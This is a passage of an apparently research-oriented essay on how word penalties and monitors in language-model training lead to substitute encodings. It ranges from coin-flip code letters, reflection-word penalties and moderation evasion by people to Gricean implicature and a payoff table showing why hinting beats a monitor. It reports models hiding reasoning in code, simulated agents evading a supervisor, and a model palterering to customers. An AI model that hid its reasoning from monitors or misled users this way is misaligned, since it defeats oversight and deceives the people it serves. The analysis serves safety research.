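p = 1 − e^(−0.075n)

where n counts each "Heads" or "Tails" as 1 and each "H" or "T" as 0.9.

The order matters because removing a forbidden letter adds little reward while the model still writes at length. Early in training, the model uses these letters often. With 60 of them, a correct answer earns about 0.02, and removing one letter adds about 0.001. Writing nothing and guessing would earn 0.5 on average. Once the model has learned to write one short line per flip, a correct answer to a six-flip problem contains six forbidden letters and earns about 0.67. Reasoning now earns more than guessing, and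 replacing a single letter raises the reward to about 0.71.

McCarthy and colleagues found that if the penalty on single letters began too early, the model could shorten its reasoning to almost nothing, and its accuracy collapsed. Skaf and colleagues prevented this by deducting 2 points for very short responses.

The researchers blocked empty reasoning, kept the outputs varied and timed the penalty to make a substitute easier to find, yet two of the three final runs still failed. A developer who penalised a few words without these precautions might well get shorter reasoning or worse answers instead of a code. However, the leading AI companies train larger models on far more samples, which gives a rare substitute more chances to appear. A few quick runs with a seven-billion-parameter model gave much the same results as the smaller model, but they are weak evidence about models many times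 that size.

### What kind of evasion this is

The coin code is steganographic only in Skaf and colleagues' loose sense, since a person who knew the question could work out within a few lines how S and D were used. The commenter who proposed "same" and "different" added that the scheme needs no secret key, and that the model itself, used as a monitor, might have recognised the letters that the string search missed.

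None of these experiments trained the model against a monitor that could judge meaning. McCarthy and colleagues call this the obvious next step for the multiplication task, but warn that a model acting as judge might have weaknesses of its own. The three multiplication runs show how quickly a list of penalised strings becomes outdated, but they don't show that a monitor that judges meaning would too.

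Another limit is that the forbidden content, an asterisk or the word "heads", was harmless. The model had to keep track of the product or the coin to earn its reward. If it stopped reasoning about the coin, it would get the answer wrong. No better-behaved way of doing the task would have earned as much, so the design ruled out the good outcome, in which a penalty leads the model to behave better.

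The experiments show that a model can preserve useful reasoning when training penalises its wording, but not how often a model would preserve a bad plan if it could drop the plan and solve the task honestly.

Skaf and colleagues claim that the penalty left the model's underlying method unchanged. This is easy to accept for multiplication, because the model still split the product into parts and only the sign between them was new. The claim fits the coin case less well, because the model in the insertion test sometimes recorded which side was up and sometimes wrote S to record only that nothing had changed. This is still a written record of the coin, but not a word-for-word translation of "heads" and "tails".

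### A word penalty in a released model

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used a word penalty while training a model for release. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the model. The Thinking version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version is supposed to answer directly.

During an early training run, the Instruct version began to reason inside its answers, filling its replies to mathematics problems with second thoughts such as "Wait, perhaps I missed a case". A customer who chose the brief version doesn't want to read, or pay for, several paragraphs of this.

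The developers noticed that such passages tend to contain the same few expressions, including "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me think". They counted these expressions and reduced the reward for a correct answer in three steps as the count rose. They did not apply the penalty to tasks where the expressions could be a legitimate part of the output.

Near the end of training, the average response to a mathematics problem contained 7.3 of these expressions in a run without the penalty and 0.6 in the run with it, a reduction of more than 90%. The reduction per 1,000 characters was smaller, from 0.75 to 0.21, or about 72%.

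The two measures differ because the responses also became shorter. Dividing one by the other gives a typical length of roughly 9,700 characters without the penalty and 2,900 with it, though these are estimates from rounded averages. Shorter responses account for about half of the twelvefold drop in trigger words, and using the words less often in a given amount of text accounts for the rest.

Kojic and colleagues counted words but did not measure whether the model still checked its work, revised its conclusions or tried a second approach using other words. The shorter responses suggest that some of this behaviour did disappear, because 2,900 characters leave much less room for it than 9,700. But a sentence such as "Checking the remaining case gives 12" contains none of the expressions they list as examples, and would serve the same purpose as one that begins with "wait". Kojic and colleagues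 also give no accuracy scores for the run without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the model lost any checking it needed.

The model could have learned to substitute other words for "wait" in this run. Kojic and colleagues did not constrain it to stay close to its starting policy, and it produced about two million responses over training (4,096 in each of 500 steps), so ordinary alternatives would have come up many times. But the model could also leave out its second thoughts altogether, which the coin task did not allow. When it can solve a problem without going back over its steps, it loses nothing by doing this, and a shorter answer with fewer trigger words earns the full reward. The developers wanted the model to respond this way, and it may mostly have done so.

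The penalty follows the method of *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which penalises both reflection and length. The paper's analysis has the same gap, because it reports a fall in the average number of reflection tokens and takes this to mean that unnecessary reflection had stopped.

### Measuring reflection apart from its words

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured the use of reflection words separately from reflection itself. They tested two small reasoning models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with a list of markers that included "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "maybe". In one condition they told the model to avoid the markers. In another they set the probability of completing any marker to zero during generation. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each response contained any checking or reconsideration,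 whatever the wording.

The larger model kept checking its work when the words were blocked. Blocking them eliminated reflection from almost none of its responses on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In one response, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and corrected the answer without using a forbidden word. Counting only the forbidden words would have wrongly suggested that the model had stopped reflecting.

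By contrast, the instruction reduced the larger model's checking on the same arithmetic problems, moving many of its responses into the group without reflection. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of academic knowledge, instructed models sometimes wrote "wait" more often than models given no instruction. Blocking removed every marker but left the checking in place. This suggests that counting markers could wrongly rank blocking as the better way to reduce checking, though the comparison is loose because the sets of problems differ.

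Blocking the markers raised the larger model's first-attempt score from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro and lowered it from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. This also suggests that the words were not essential to the reasoning, since we would expect larger losses if they were. The smaller model's score on hard competition mathematics fell from 15.1% to 10.1%, but that test has only 30 problems. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger model is less affected by blocked words because it has more ways to say the same thing.

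The study relied on a single judge model for its verdicts on reflection, and that model may be biased. The study also cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, so some of the improvement might come from shorter reasoning that reached an answer before the limit.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a similar account of a narrower intervention. The method blocks "wait" only where the model gives the word a low probability, which is usually where it is about to confirm something it already has right. The outputs became shorter without a loss of performance, and the model could still use other words to introduce a check where it needed one.

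Neither of these studies trained the model with a penalty. Blocking a word during generation doesn't change the model's tendencies, so a model that tends to check its work will start the check with another word. Training can weaken the tendency to check, especially when short answers get as much reward as long ones. JetBrains's penalty may therefore have removed more reflection than blocking the same words would have. Running a judge like Yu and colleagues' on the Mellum responses from the runs with and without the penalty would show how much of the checking disappeared and how much was only reworded.

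## Euphemism and coded speech among people under taboo and moderation

People have long avoided naming certain things, and dictionaries and archives record many of the substitutes they used. Some of these word histories cover centuries, while the training runs in the last section lasted hours or days, so the histories can show what happens to a substitute after it has caught on.

### How a substitute takes on a meaning

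Suppose the shop with the faulty blender has human sales staff, and the manager forbids them to call the machine faulty. One of them tells a customer that it is "best for occasional use". The customer notices a pile of returned blenders behind the counter and realizes the machine is faulty. At this stage the phrase depends on context they share, because someone who couldn't see the pile might take the phrase literally.

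After a few weeks of repetition, the staff no longer need the pile and think "faulty" as soon as they hear "best for occasional use". The phrase is now a convention, and a new employee can learn it without knowing how it began. Eventually the customers learn it too. The phrase then puts them off as much as "faulty" did, and the staff need another one.

Linguists call this last stage contamination. Kate Burridge writes in *Euphemism and Language Change* that the next generation of speakers learns the polite word as the ordinary name for the thing, and the word no longer softens it. She and Keith Allan propose a law of semantic change, which holds that bad connotations drive out good ones. They also distinguish euphemisms ("pass away") from dysphemisms, which are offensive ("croak"), and orthophemisms, which are direct but neutral ("die").

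Burridge finds support for this law in a 1957 study by Charles Osgood and colleagues, who asked people to rate words on seven-point scales such as good to bad and strong to weak. An expression's unfavourable association tended to dominate how people interpreted the words around it.

In *The Euphemism Treadmill* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker gave the cycle of replacing euphemisms its best-known name, though Wiktionary's entry on *euphemism treadmill* credits Sharon Henderson Taylor with the term "euphemism cycle" twenty years earlier. In Pinker's main example, "water closet" gave way to "toilet", then "bathroom", then "rest room". He concludes that "concepts, not words, are in charge", because a new name takes on the concept's associations without improving them.

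### A dated example

The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), a professional body, has renamed itself repeatedly. The table lists the term in each name for the condition or the people who had it.

| Name adopted in | Words used |
|---|---|
| 1876 | "idiotic and feebleminded persons" |
| 1906 | "the feebleminded" |
| 1933 | "mental deficiency" |
| 1987 | "mental retardation" |
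| 2007 | "intellectual and developmental disabilities" |

The first four names lasted 30, 27, 54 and 20 years, and each used terms that professionals considered proper at the time. *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill* (Karen Stollznow, 2020) points out that "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" also began as clinical terms.

*Beyond Terminology* (Ford, Acosta and Sutcliffe, 2019) describes how people with intellectual disabilities and their families campaigned to get "mental retardation" out of federal law. They wanted to remove a stigma, not to hide what they were talking about.

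AAIDD's *Historical Context* reports that the three leading organisations in the field have agreed for more than 50 years on the condition's essential elements: substantial limits in intellectual functioning and in adaptive behaviour, with onset during development. A new definition therefore can't explain the 2007 name change.

Other words have lost their neutral sense faster. Burridge dates the adjective "geriatric" to the 1920s, when it was a neutral medical word, and finds that it had become contemptuous in everyday use by the 1960s. "Senile" once meant only "belonging to old age", and in 1823 Charles Lamb could still write admiringly of a man's "green and vigorous senility".

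### Do euphemisms really wear out?

Word histories are easy to cherry-pick. Anyone who believes in the euphemism treadmill will remember "geriatric" but may not think of "elderly", which has been in English since the early 1600s and is still fairly polite. Burridge gives several examples of euphemisms that have lasted. English speakers have used "sleep with" for sex since the 10th century and "pass away" for dying since the 14th.

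She also offers a small test using English nouns for smells. The words that have referred to smells longest tend to be the most unpleasant, as contamination predicts. "Stench" dates from 893 and "stink" from about 1000, while "perfume" dates from 1667 and "aroma", in this sense, from the 1800s. However, the pleasant words also came from French, which English speakers have long associated with refinement, so their origin may explain some of the pattern.

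By contrast, a study by McGlone, Beck and Pfiester, which Burridge discusses, found that people rated familiar euphemisms as more polite than unfamiliar ones. "Pass away", for example, was rated more polite than "jump the last hurdle". McGlone and his colleagues argue that a familiar euphemism works like camouflage because listeners process it without thinking, whereas an unusual one makes them wonder why the speaker is being indirect.

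Burridge accepts that familiarity may help some euphemisms last, but replies that an expression has to survive before it can become familiar. A survey of current euphemisms also can't include those that have already stopped working as euphemisms. Nobody would list "geriatric" today, for example, so the familiar items are mostly survivors. The survey is good evidence that long use doesn't always ruin a euphemism, but it can't show how often it does.

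McGlone and colleagues suggest that names change because the things they name change, as toilets did. Burridge objects that people normally keep the old word when technology changes. We still write with a "pen", which once meant a feather, and call a car's instrument panel a "dashboard", which once meant a board that kept mud off a coach driver.

Burridge notes that long-lived euphemisms such as "pass away" and "a certain age" are very general and refer to their subject only indirectly. Even so, she regards their long lives as an anomaly and says that the lifespan of some euphemisms remains a mystery.

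Large collections of text (corpora) allow a less selective test. *What should we call mental ill health?* (Haslam and Baes, 2024) tracked 24 terms from 1940 to 2019, formed by pairing each of four expressions, such as "mental" and "psychiatric", with each of six nouns, such as "disease", "illness" and "problem". The study used Google Books, which has about 1.4 trillion words and other tokens for the period, and a much smaller collection of American texts from newspapers, television and other sources.

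They found one replacement of the expected kind, in which "mental disease" fell steeply between the 1940s and the 1960s while "mental illness" rose. Despite decades of criticism, "mental illness" has made up at least half of all uses of the 24 terms since the 1960s. Milder alternatives such as "mental health problem" grew quickly but remained rare.

This is evidence against a euphemism treadmill that runs at a steady speed, but it doesn't test contamination. Haslam and Baes counted how often people used a term, and a term can become more common and more insulting at the same time. They would also have missed any euphemism that contained none of the words on their list.

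*Dying or Departing?* (Al-Laith, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) found that metaphorical euphemisms for death became more common in late 19th-century Danish and Norwegian novels, while fixed literal expressions declined. Death was described more literally in novels set in their own time than in historical novels. These counts of use don't show whether any particular metaphor lost its softening effect.

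For *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* (2016), Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues asked 530 American adults to imagine situations such as choosing a roommate and to rank four candidates. One candidate's description varied only in its label, which was "special needs", "a disability", a named disability such as blindness, or no label at all. Participants viewed the candidate more negatively under "special needs" than under "a disability". The euphemism did no better than the plain term even among people with a personal connection to disability.

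The result shows that "special needs" fails as a euphemism today. It doesn't show that the phrase became less effective over time, because nobody ran the same experiment when it was new. Participants also associated the phrase with a narrower set of conditions, mainly developmental ones, and it left them with more unanswered questions, so its vagueness may partly explain why it fails.

### Why a word might wear out

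Social pressure to sound positive could also drive the treadmill, alongside contamination. Gerhard Schaden, in *Changes In Expressive Meaning*, observes that linguists have rarely given a precise mechanism for the treadmill and proposes a computer simulation. Each simulated speaker has an attitude towards something, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is under social pressure to appear well disposed towards it. Speakers choose the most positive term they can use credibly. As listeners get used to these terms, they infer less warmth from them, and a term that used to signal warmth becomes the minimum expected. People with very positive attitudes then introduce a new term to stand out, and the cycle starts again.

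The cycle appears in the simulation whether attitudes stay fixed or move towards what people say. This matters for Pinker's suggestion that we will know minorities have achieved equal respect when their names stop changing. If Schaden is right, names could keep changing while attitudes improve, so a new word is poor evidence of what people think of the thing it names.

Words can also improve. Grammarphobia's *On the euphemism treadmill* (2026) calls this amelioration, the opposite of pejoration. "Queer" was a term of abuse for much of the 20th century, but Burridge notes that many people now prefer it because it covers more groups than "gay" and "lesbian".

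Burridge explains that people who use code words for drugs and the drug trade have to replace a term once outsiders know what it means. She describes a White House glossary of more than 2,300 such street terms. A euphemism, by contrast, can fail even though everyone was always meant to understand it. Slang wears out because it has to sound fresh. In one study she cites, fewer than 10% of the slang expressions used by students at an American university survived for 15 years.

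### What happened when Instagram restricted tags

Online moderation resembles a penalty on a language model more than etiquette does, because the platform sets an explicit rule and a program often enforces it. The best-known case is Instagram's. In 2012, after press reports about posts that encouraged eating disorders, it stopped returning search results for some of their hashtags and put warnings on others. People use hashtags to find posts on a subject, so blocking the search cuts a post off from readers who don't already follow its author.

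Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, carried out the first large quantitative study of what followed. They searched 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, before and after the restrictions, for altered spellings of the restricted tags. Users had adopted many such variants, which became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used these variants. Posts tagged with them also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

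The university's headline also claims that banning words makes things worse, but the study can't support a claim that strong. The people who learned a new spelling were probably the most committed to begin with. If the ban drove away everyone with a casual interest, the remaining group would be smaller, more active and more troubled, even if nobody in it had changed their behaviour. To find out whether the ban increased harmful posting, we would need to compare the platform with a similar one that had no ban, or at least count the people who stopped posting.

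The study shows that the restriction didn't remove the content and a list of the original tags would have missed a growing part of it. A person can easily recognise a simple altered spelling, much like "tumpsus" in the logic experiment.

*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) found that some users later began to avoid hashtags and other textual clues that would connect their posts with eating disorders. A program that searches text for variants can't catch posts without such clues. The article also warns that many of the posts are hard to classify, since only some openly promote eating disorders.

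Evidence from other platforms favours moderation more. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. People on all three expressed worries and looked for support in similar ways, but platforms with weaker moderation, such as Twitter/X, allowed groups to form in which users amplified one another's enthusiasm for anorexia. The platforms also differ in many other ways, such as who uses them and how they recommend posts, so moderation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison covers entire discussions, while the 15–30% figure describes people who had already got around the restriction.

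The two findings are compatible if moderation limits how far a community spreads but leaves its core intact. Chancellor's suggestions fit this reading. She proposed that Instagram keep the tags searchable but first show links to organisations that offer help, or that its search box suggest recovery-related terms.

### Algospeak and keyword censorship

TikTok users change or invent words so that an automated system won't restrict their videos, a practice they call "algospeak." Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about it in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. Many were discussing subjects, such as sexuality, that they believed the platform treated unfairly, and they wanted to avoid restriction while making sure their intended audience could still find them.

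The creators found the system's decisions inconsistent and often made without regard to context, so they had to guess what it would block. People may therefore avoid a word in their videos because they believe it is forbidden, whether or not it is, which makes algospeak a poor guide to a platform's actual rules. We also can't determine from interviews with 19 people how common the practice is or how often it works.

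Chinese censorship allows a more direct measurement, because researchers can see whether a post stays online. On Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, some users replaced censored keywords with words that sound the same. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) tested a program that did this automatically. The altered posts stayed online three times as long as the originals, which censors had removed, and a majority of the native speakers they asked could understand 99% of the altered posts.

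The substitution delayed censorship but did not end it. The researchers estimated that dealing with these posts would take the censors about 15 extra hours of human work a day for each keyword. Because the altered words are ordinary Chinese words, a filter that blocked all of them would also block a lot of innocent text.

### What substitution costs

A substitute can get past the filter and still communicate less well than the word it replaced. Bans may therefore have some effect even though, in these cases, the subject always comes back under another name.

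Newcomers lose the most, because they can search for the ordinary name of a subject but not for a variant they don't know. Burridge describes this exclusion as part of the purpose of underworld slang and some trade jargons, which keep police, customers or competitors from understanding what is said. It is a serious loss for a support group, or for a TikTok creator trying to reach teenagers with health advice.

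The meaning may also blur. Burridge discusses "third age", which the historian Peter Laslett used for an active period of personal fulfilment before a fourth age of dependence. Most people had never heard of his four ages, so they took "third age" to mean old age in general. In the Weibo experiment the meaning survived well, but the test counted a post as understood if most participants got it, so a post could pass even if nearly half of them missed the point.

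A ban can reduce communication even when its filter misses every coded post, because fewer readers find the posts. Suppose people publish 1,000 posts a week on a forbidden subject and each reaches 200 readers who understand it, giving 200,000 successful readings. The platform then blocks searches for the usual tag, and every author switches to a variant that the filter doesn't catch. If only 40% of the previous readers find the variant and 90% of those understand it, successful readings fall by 64%, to 72,000. Even if these remaining readers responded 30% more often, the total response would still be less than half its earlier level.

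These figures are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse for the platform. Evaluating a ban requires measuring how many people the content reaches and what they take from it, as well as how often the filter fires. The 2.5 million Instagram posts show that people kept publishing, but not how many potential readers never found them.

### Simulated users

Language models can reproduce some of this adaptation when asked to. *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes model-driven agents that tried to pass information to each other while a supervisor model interrupted any conversation that broke its rules and explained why. The agents used this feedback to revise their approach. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added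 a procedure that selected and combined successful approaches. Over successive rounds, the agents talked for longer without interruption and passed on information more accurately. The researchers also asked 40 people to judge how realistic the results were. Because the researchers instructed the agents to avoid detection, the simulations show that models can adapt to a supervisor that judges meaning, but not that they would do so unprompted.

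### How speakers differ from a trained model

People who use a code word generally know what they are hiding and from whom. They can propose a word to their friends, explain it, and drop it when a moderator catches on. A model under a word penalty can use a code word without any of this knowledge. In the coin experiment, S came to stand for heads without anyone agreeing that it should.

The purpose of the constraint often differs too. Most taboos restrict how people talk about a subject without trying to remove it from conversation. Someone who objects to "croaked" at a funeral has no objection to "passed away", although both mean "died". Centuries of euphemisms for death are therefore weak evidence about whether a ban on a concept can succeed, because nobody was trying to stop people from mentioning death. The Instagram and Weibo cases are closer to such a ban, since the authorities wanted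 to remove the content itself.

Human listeners also learn what a new word refers to, and their reaction to it changes, which pushes speakers to find another. With a fixed list of forbidden strings, a model that has replaced the asterisk with "times" can keep writing "times" until a developer adds the word to the list. That addition resembles the discovery of a drug dealer's code more than the slow decline of "geriatric".

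A human community that adopts an obscure term loses newcomers, which discourages it from making its language too obscure. A model's private reasoning involves no newcomers, so this restraint is missing.

Models learn many euphemisms for death, dismissal and disability from text written by people. A penalty on the blunt term can therefore make "passed away" or "let go" more common in a model's output, even though the model has no embarrassment to avoid.

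## Conveying a blocked concept by implicature

When someone replaces a blocked expression with a euphemism or code word, a developer can add the new expression to the list. But speakers can also convey an idea without using any expression for it. If the shop's assistant answers a question about the blender's motor by praising the colour and the lid, customers may suspect that the motor is faulty, although neither "colour" nor "lid" means "faulty".

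In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), H. P. Grice used the term implicature for what a speaker suggests without stating. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener has to infer that the friend might be dishonest, because the speaker never says so.

### How listeners work out an implicature

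Grice bases his account on the cooperative principle, which is that participants expect each other to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires at that point. He divides this expectation into four kinds of maxims.

| Category | What listeners expect of a speaker |
|---|---|
| Quantity | To give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more |
| Quality | To avoid saying what they believe is false or have too little evidence for |
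| Relation | To be relevant |
| Manner | To be clear, brief and orderly |

People often fail to meet these expectations. They may openly decline to meet them, as when someone says "my lips are sealed". They may be unable to satisfy two maxims at once. For example, someone who says a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" when the listener needs an address probably doesn't know the town. They may also break a maxim quietly, which can mislead the listener, or flout it, breaking it so obviously that the listener looks for a reason.

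Grice illustrates flouting with a reference letter. A student has applied for a job in philosophy, and his tutor writes only that his English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The inference is the same if the letter praises nothing but his punctuality:

1. The tutor has written that the student is punctual, which is far less than the employer needs to know.
2. The tutor isn't refusing to help, because then he wouldn't have written at all.
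3. He isn't short of information, because he taught the student.
4. He must therefore know something that he is reluctant to write down, and the likeliest explanation is that the student is no good at philosophy.
5. He knows that the employer can work this out, and he has done nothing to prevent it.

The customer can reason about the blender in the same way. The question was about the motor, but the answer was about the colour and the lid. A shop's assistant presumably has the product details, and praising a good motor would help sell the blender, so the motor probably isn't good.

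This inference depends on what the customer believes about the assistant. If the customer thinks it misread the question or had no information about the motor, the irrelevant answer needs no further explanation. The same words may therefore convey less from a chatbot than from a salesperson.

### Why a longer word list cannot help

Suppose a university forbids negative comments in references and checks letters for words such as "weak" and "lazy". The letter about punctuality passes. If the university then adds "punctual" to the list, the tutor can write that the student always arrives on time, and the employer will reach the same conclusion. Grice calls this nondetachability. When an inference depends on what someone said and not on how they phrased it, saying the same thing another way normally carries the same implicature.

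A word list cannot detect the letter's message because the message depends on what the letter leaves out. Blocking every reference to punctuality would also stop honest letters about students who are both punctual and brilliant. To detect the implicature, a monitor would need information about what the employer needed to learn and what the tutor could have told them.

Speakers can also cancel an implicature. If the tutor adds that the student is the best philosopher he has taught, the unfavourable inference disappears and the letter doesn't contradict itself. By contrast, "the blender is faulty, but nothing is wrong with it" is a contradiction. This difference gives a rough way to tell an implicature from a code word. Staff who already use "best for occasional use" to mean "faulty" would hear a contradiction if someone added "and it works perfectly every day", while a newcomer would only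 find it odd.

An implicature is also less precise than a statement. Grice accepts that several explanations may fit what someone has said, so the implied meaning is an open list of possibilities. A customer who hears only about the lid might conclude that the motor is weak, noisy or unreliable, but could hardly guess that it overheats after a few minutes. A ban that turns statements into hints may therefore still remove most of the useful detail.

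The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to theories of this kind, including that they predict too many implicatures and that speakers often have goals other than cooperation. Someone who hints to avoid a penalty for speaking plainly has such a goal.

### A model of indirect speech

In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee ask why people hint, since a hint takes more effort than a plain statement and the listener may miss it. They argue that conversation mixes cooperation with conflict. In their main example, a police officer stops a driver, who considers offering a bribe but doesn't know whether the officer is honest.

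| The driver | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't offer a bribe | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offers a bribe openly | Goes free | Arrest |
| Hints at a bribe | Goes free | Ticket |

The hint gives the driver the better result whether the officer is honest or corrupt. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bribe costs $50, the ticket $200 and an arrest the equivalent of $5,000, and that half of all officers are honest. Saying nothing costs $200. On average, an open bribe costs $2,525 and a hint costs $125.

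This works only if corrupt officers act on vaguer remarks than honest officers do. Pinker and colleagues write the driver's expected cost as

y = q · [c2·Lh + c1·(1 − Lh)] + (1 − q) · [c0·Lc + c1·(1 − Lc)]

where q is the share of honest officers, and c0, c1 and c2 are the costs of the bribe, the ticket and the arrest. Lh and Lc are the probabilities that an honest and a corrupt officer will act on the remark as a bribe, and both rise as the remark becomes more direct. If the two kinds of officer respond identically, we can replace Lh and Lc with a single L and rearrange:

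y = c1 + L · [q·(c2 − c1) − (1 − q)·(c1 − c0)]

The bracket doesn't depend on how direct the remark is. If the bracket is positive, the driver should keep L as low as possible by saying nothing, and if it is negative, an open bribe is best. A hint therefore never does better than both silence and an open bribe.

Pinker and colleagues explain why honest officers might not arrest a driver even when they understand the hint. Innocent drivers also make vague remarks, and a failed arrest can expose the officer to a charge of false arrest. A corrupt officer can accept the bribe without proof that would stand up in court.

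### Insinuation and deniability

In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp examines insinuation, in which a speaker uses an innocuous sentence to convey a risky message. In 1926, a Michigan newspaper reported that bank robbers in Detroit had asked a cashier about his children and whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything happened to break up the family. The questions were literally about family life, but the cashier understood them as a threat.

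Camp argues that speakers can deny such messages, even when everybody has understood them, because the listener relies on assumptions particular to the situation, such as tone, timing and who is asking. The speaker can pretend that other assumptions applied. This works as long as some other reasonable interpretation would make the remark a sensible contribution to the conversation. Sometimes every reasonable interpretation includes the risky message, so Camp rejects the view that nobody can ever pin an insinuation on a speaker.

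Social habit may also protect the speaker. MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (2026) describes work by the philosopher Sam Berstler, who argues that groups often agree not to acknowledge what they all know. In her example, an employee looks pointedly at a colleague who has leaked information and announces that nobody there would ever leak anything. The others let the remark pass because an open accusation could start a conflict none of them wants.

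### When the punisher is a monitor

Only some of these reasons for indirectness apply to a monitored language model. The driver hints because he doesn't know which kind of officer he faces, and Lee and Pinker make this uncertainty central to their theory in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*. But a monitored reply goes to both the customer and the monitor, so the model has a reason to hint even without such uncertainty. Grice describes a closer parallel, in which two adults talk obscurely in front of a child, hoping that they will understand each other and the child won't.

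To adapt the model to this case, let v be the reward a language model gets in training when the customer understands that the blender is faulty, and k the penalty it gets when the monitor fires.

| Reply | Customer understands | Monitor fires | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no sign of the fault | No | No | 0 |
| Hints at the fault | Yes | No | v |
| States the fault | Yes | Yes | v − k |

If v is positive, the hint earns the most regardless of the penalty's size, just as a heavier penalty on one wording for cheating did little to reduce the use of its synonym. If the monitor flagged every hint that customers could understand, hints would also earn v − k, and silence would be the best choice whenever the penalty exceeded v.

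If v is zero, hinting does not increase the model's reward. A shop that rewards its assistant for sales may make v negative, because customers who suspect a fault are less likely to buy. Training would then favour replies that hide the fault, with or without a ban.

Like the honest officer, developers have a reason to be cautious, and to set a monitor's threshold higher than a suspicious customer would. Many innocent replies praise a blender's colour, so flagging all of them would block a lot of harmless text. A monitor can also miss a hint because it lacks context. Pinker and colleagues point out that an eavesdropper can understand a plain statement without its context, but not always a hint. The same applies to a monitor that receives the reply without the customer's question or the product file.

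The social reasons for indirectness carry over less well to classifiers. Pinker and colleagues describe diners who bribe a head waiter indirectly to avoid embarrassment, and would-be lovers who invite someone to see their etchings so that both can stay friends if the answer is no. A classifier has no friendship to preserve, so it has no reason to ignore what it detects. It also doesn't ask the model what it meant, so denial is useless unless a person later investigates.

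Developers also don't need to assume that the model plans its deniability. Antonio Monaco argues in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* that even human speakers can insinuate something without intending to exploit its deniability. Grice's definition of implicature does require the speaker to think that the listener can work out the message. But if implicature simply means what a listener infers beyond the words, training can select for it without any such thought in the model.

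Implicature needs a reader, so a hint is more useful in an answer than in a model's private reasoning. Unlike a code word, a hint can work before the reader has learned any convention.

### Models trained to hint

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, each to convey a different common noun without using it. The training conversations contained hints about the noun but never the noun itself, so each model had to infer its secret word from the hints.

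The researchers then tried to recover the words. They asked the models directly, wrote prompts designed to extract the secret, and asked a second model, Gemma 3 12B, to guess from the hints. They also used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely.

| Method | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to extract it | 17.5% |
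| Second model reading the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per try | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per try | 75% |

A filter for the secret word would almost never have flagged these hints, but another model could usually tell what they were about. Its individual guesses were right 54.5% of the time. The logit lens also found the word in many cases, which confirms that the models represented it internally while avoiding it in their text. In this experiment, reading the hints worked better than examining the activations.

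That comparison may not hold elsewhere, because these models had learned to give helpful hints and the guesser knew there was a word to find. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that the method would work on a model concealing something more complex, such as a hidden objective.

The models also refused to confirm the secret when a user guessed it correctly. These refusals resemble the denials Camp describes, but they have a simpler explanation. The user always guessed wrong in the training conversations, so the models were trained only on examples of guesses being rejected.

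### Misleading with true statements

A speaker can also use omission to create a false impression. Someone who hears praise for the lid without having asked about the motor may assume that the assistant has mentioned everything important and buy the blender with confidence. In Grice's terms, the assistant has quietly violated the maxim of Quantity. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. A ban on naming faults could turn some plain warnings into paltering, because a reply that warns a suspicious customer can reassure a trusting one.

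*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured paltering before and after a model was trained on feedback about its answers. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. The main test used 1,200 scenarios in a simulated shop. In each, a customer who could see only the prices of three products asked for a particular feature. The assistant could see a table of the products' features, sometimes with gaps.

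In one scenario, a customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before the training, the assistant named the two models that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. Afterwards, it recommended a third machine, at $268, saying it "may" meet the requirement and praising it for being bagless and needing no battery. It didn't mention that the table listed this machine as heavy and noisy and gave no filter type for it. It also called the machine popular with customers, which nothing in the table supported, so even this example of paltering doesn't consist entirely of true statements.

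Liang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether each reply contained paltering. They report that in the shop scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8% after training. It rose much less in two broader sets of scenarios, by 7.9% where assistants gave advice in 100 different roles and by 4.1% on political questions.

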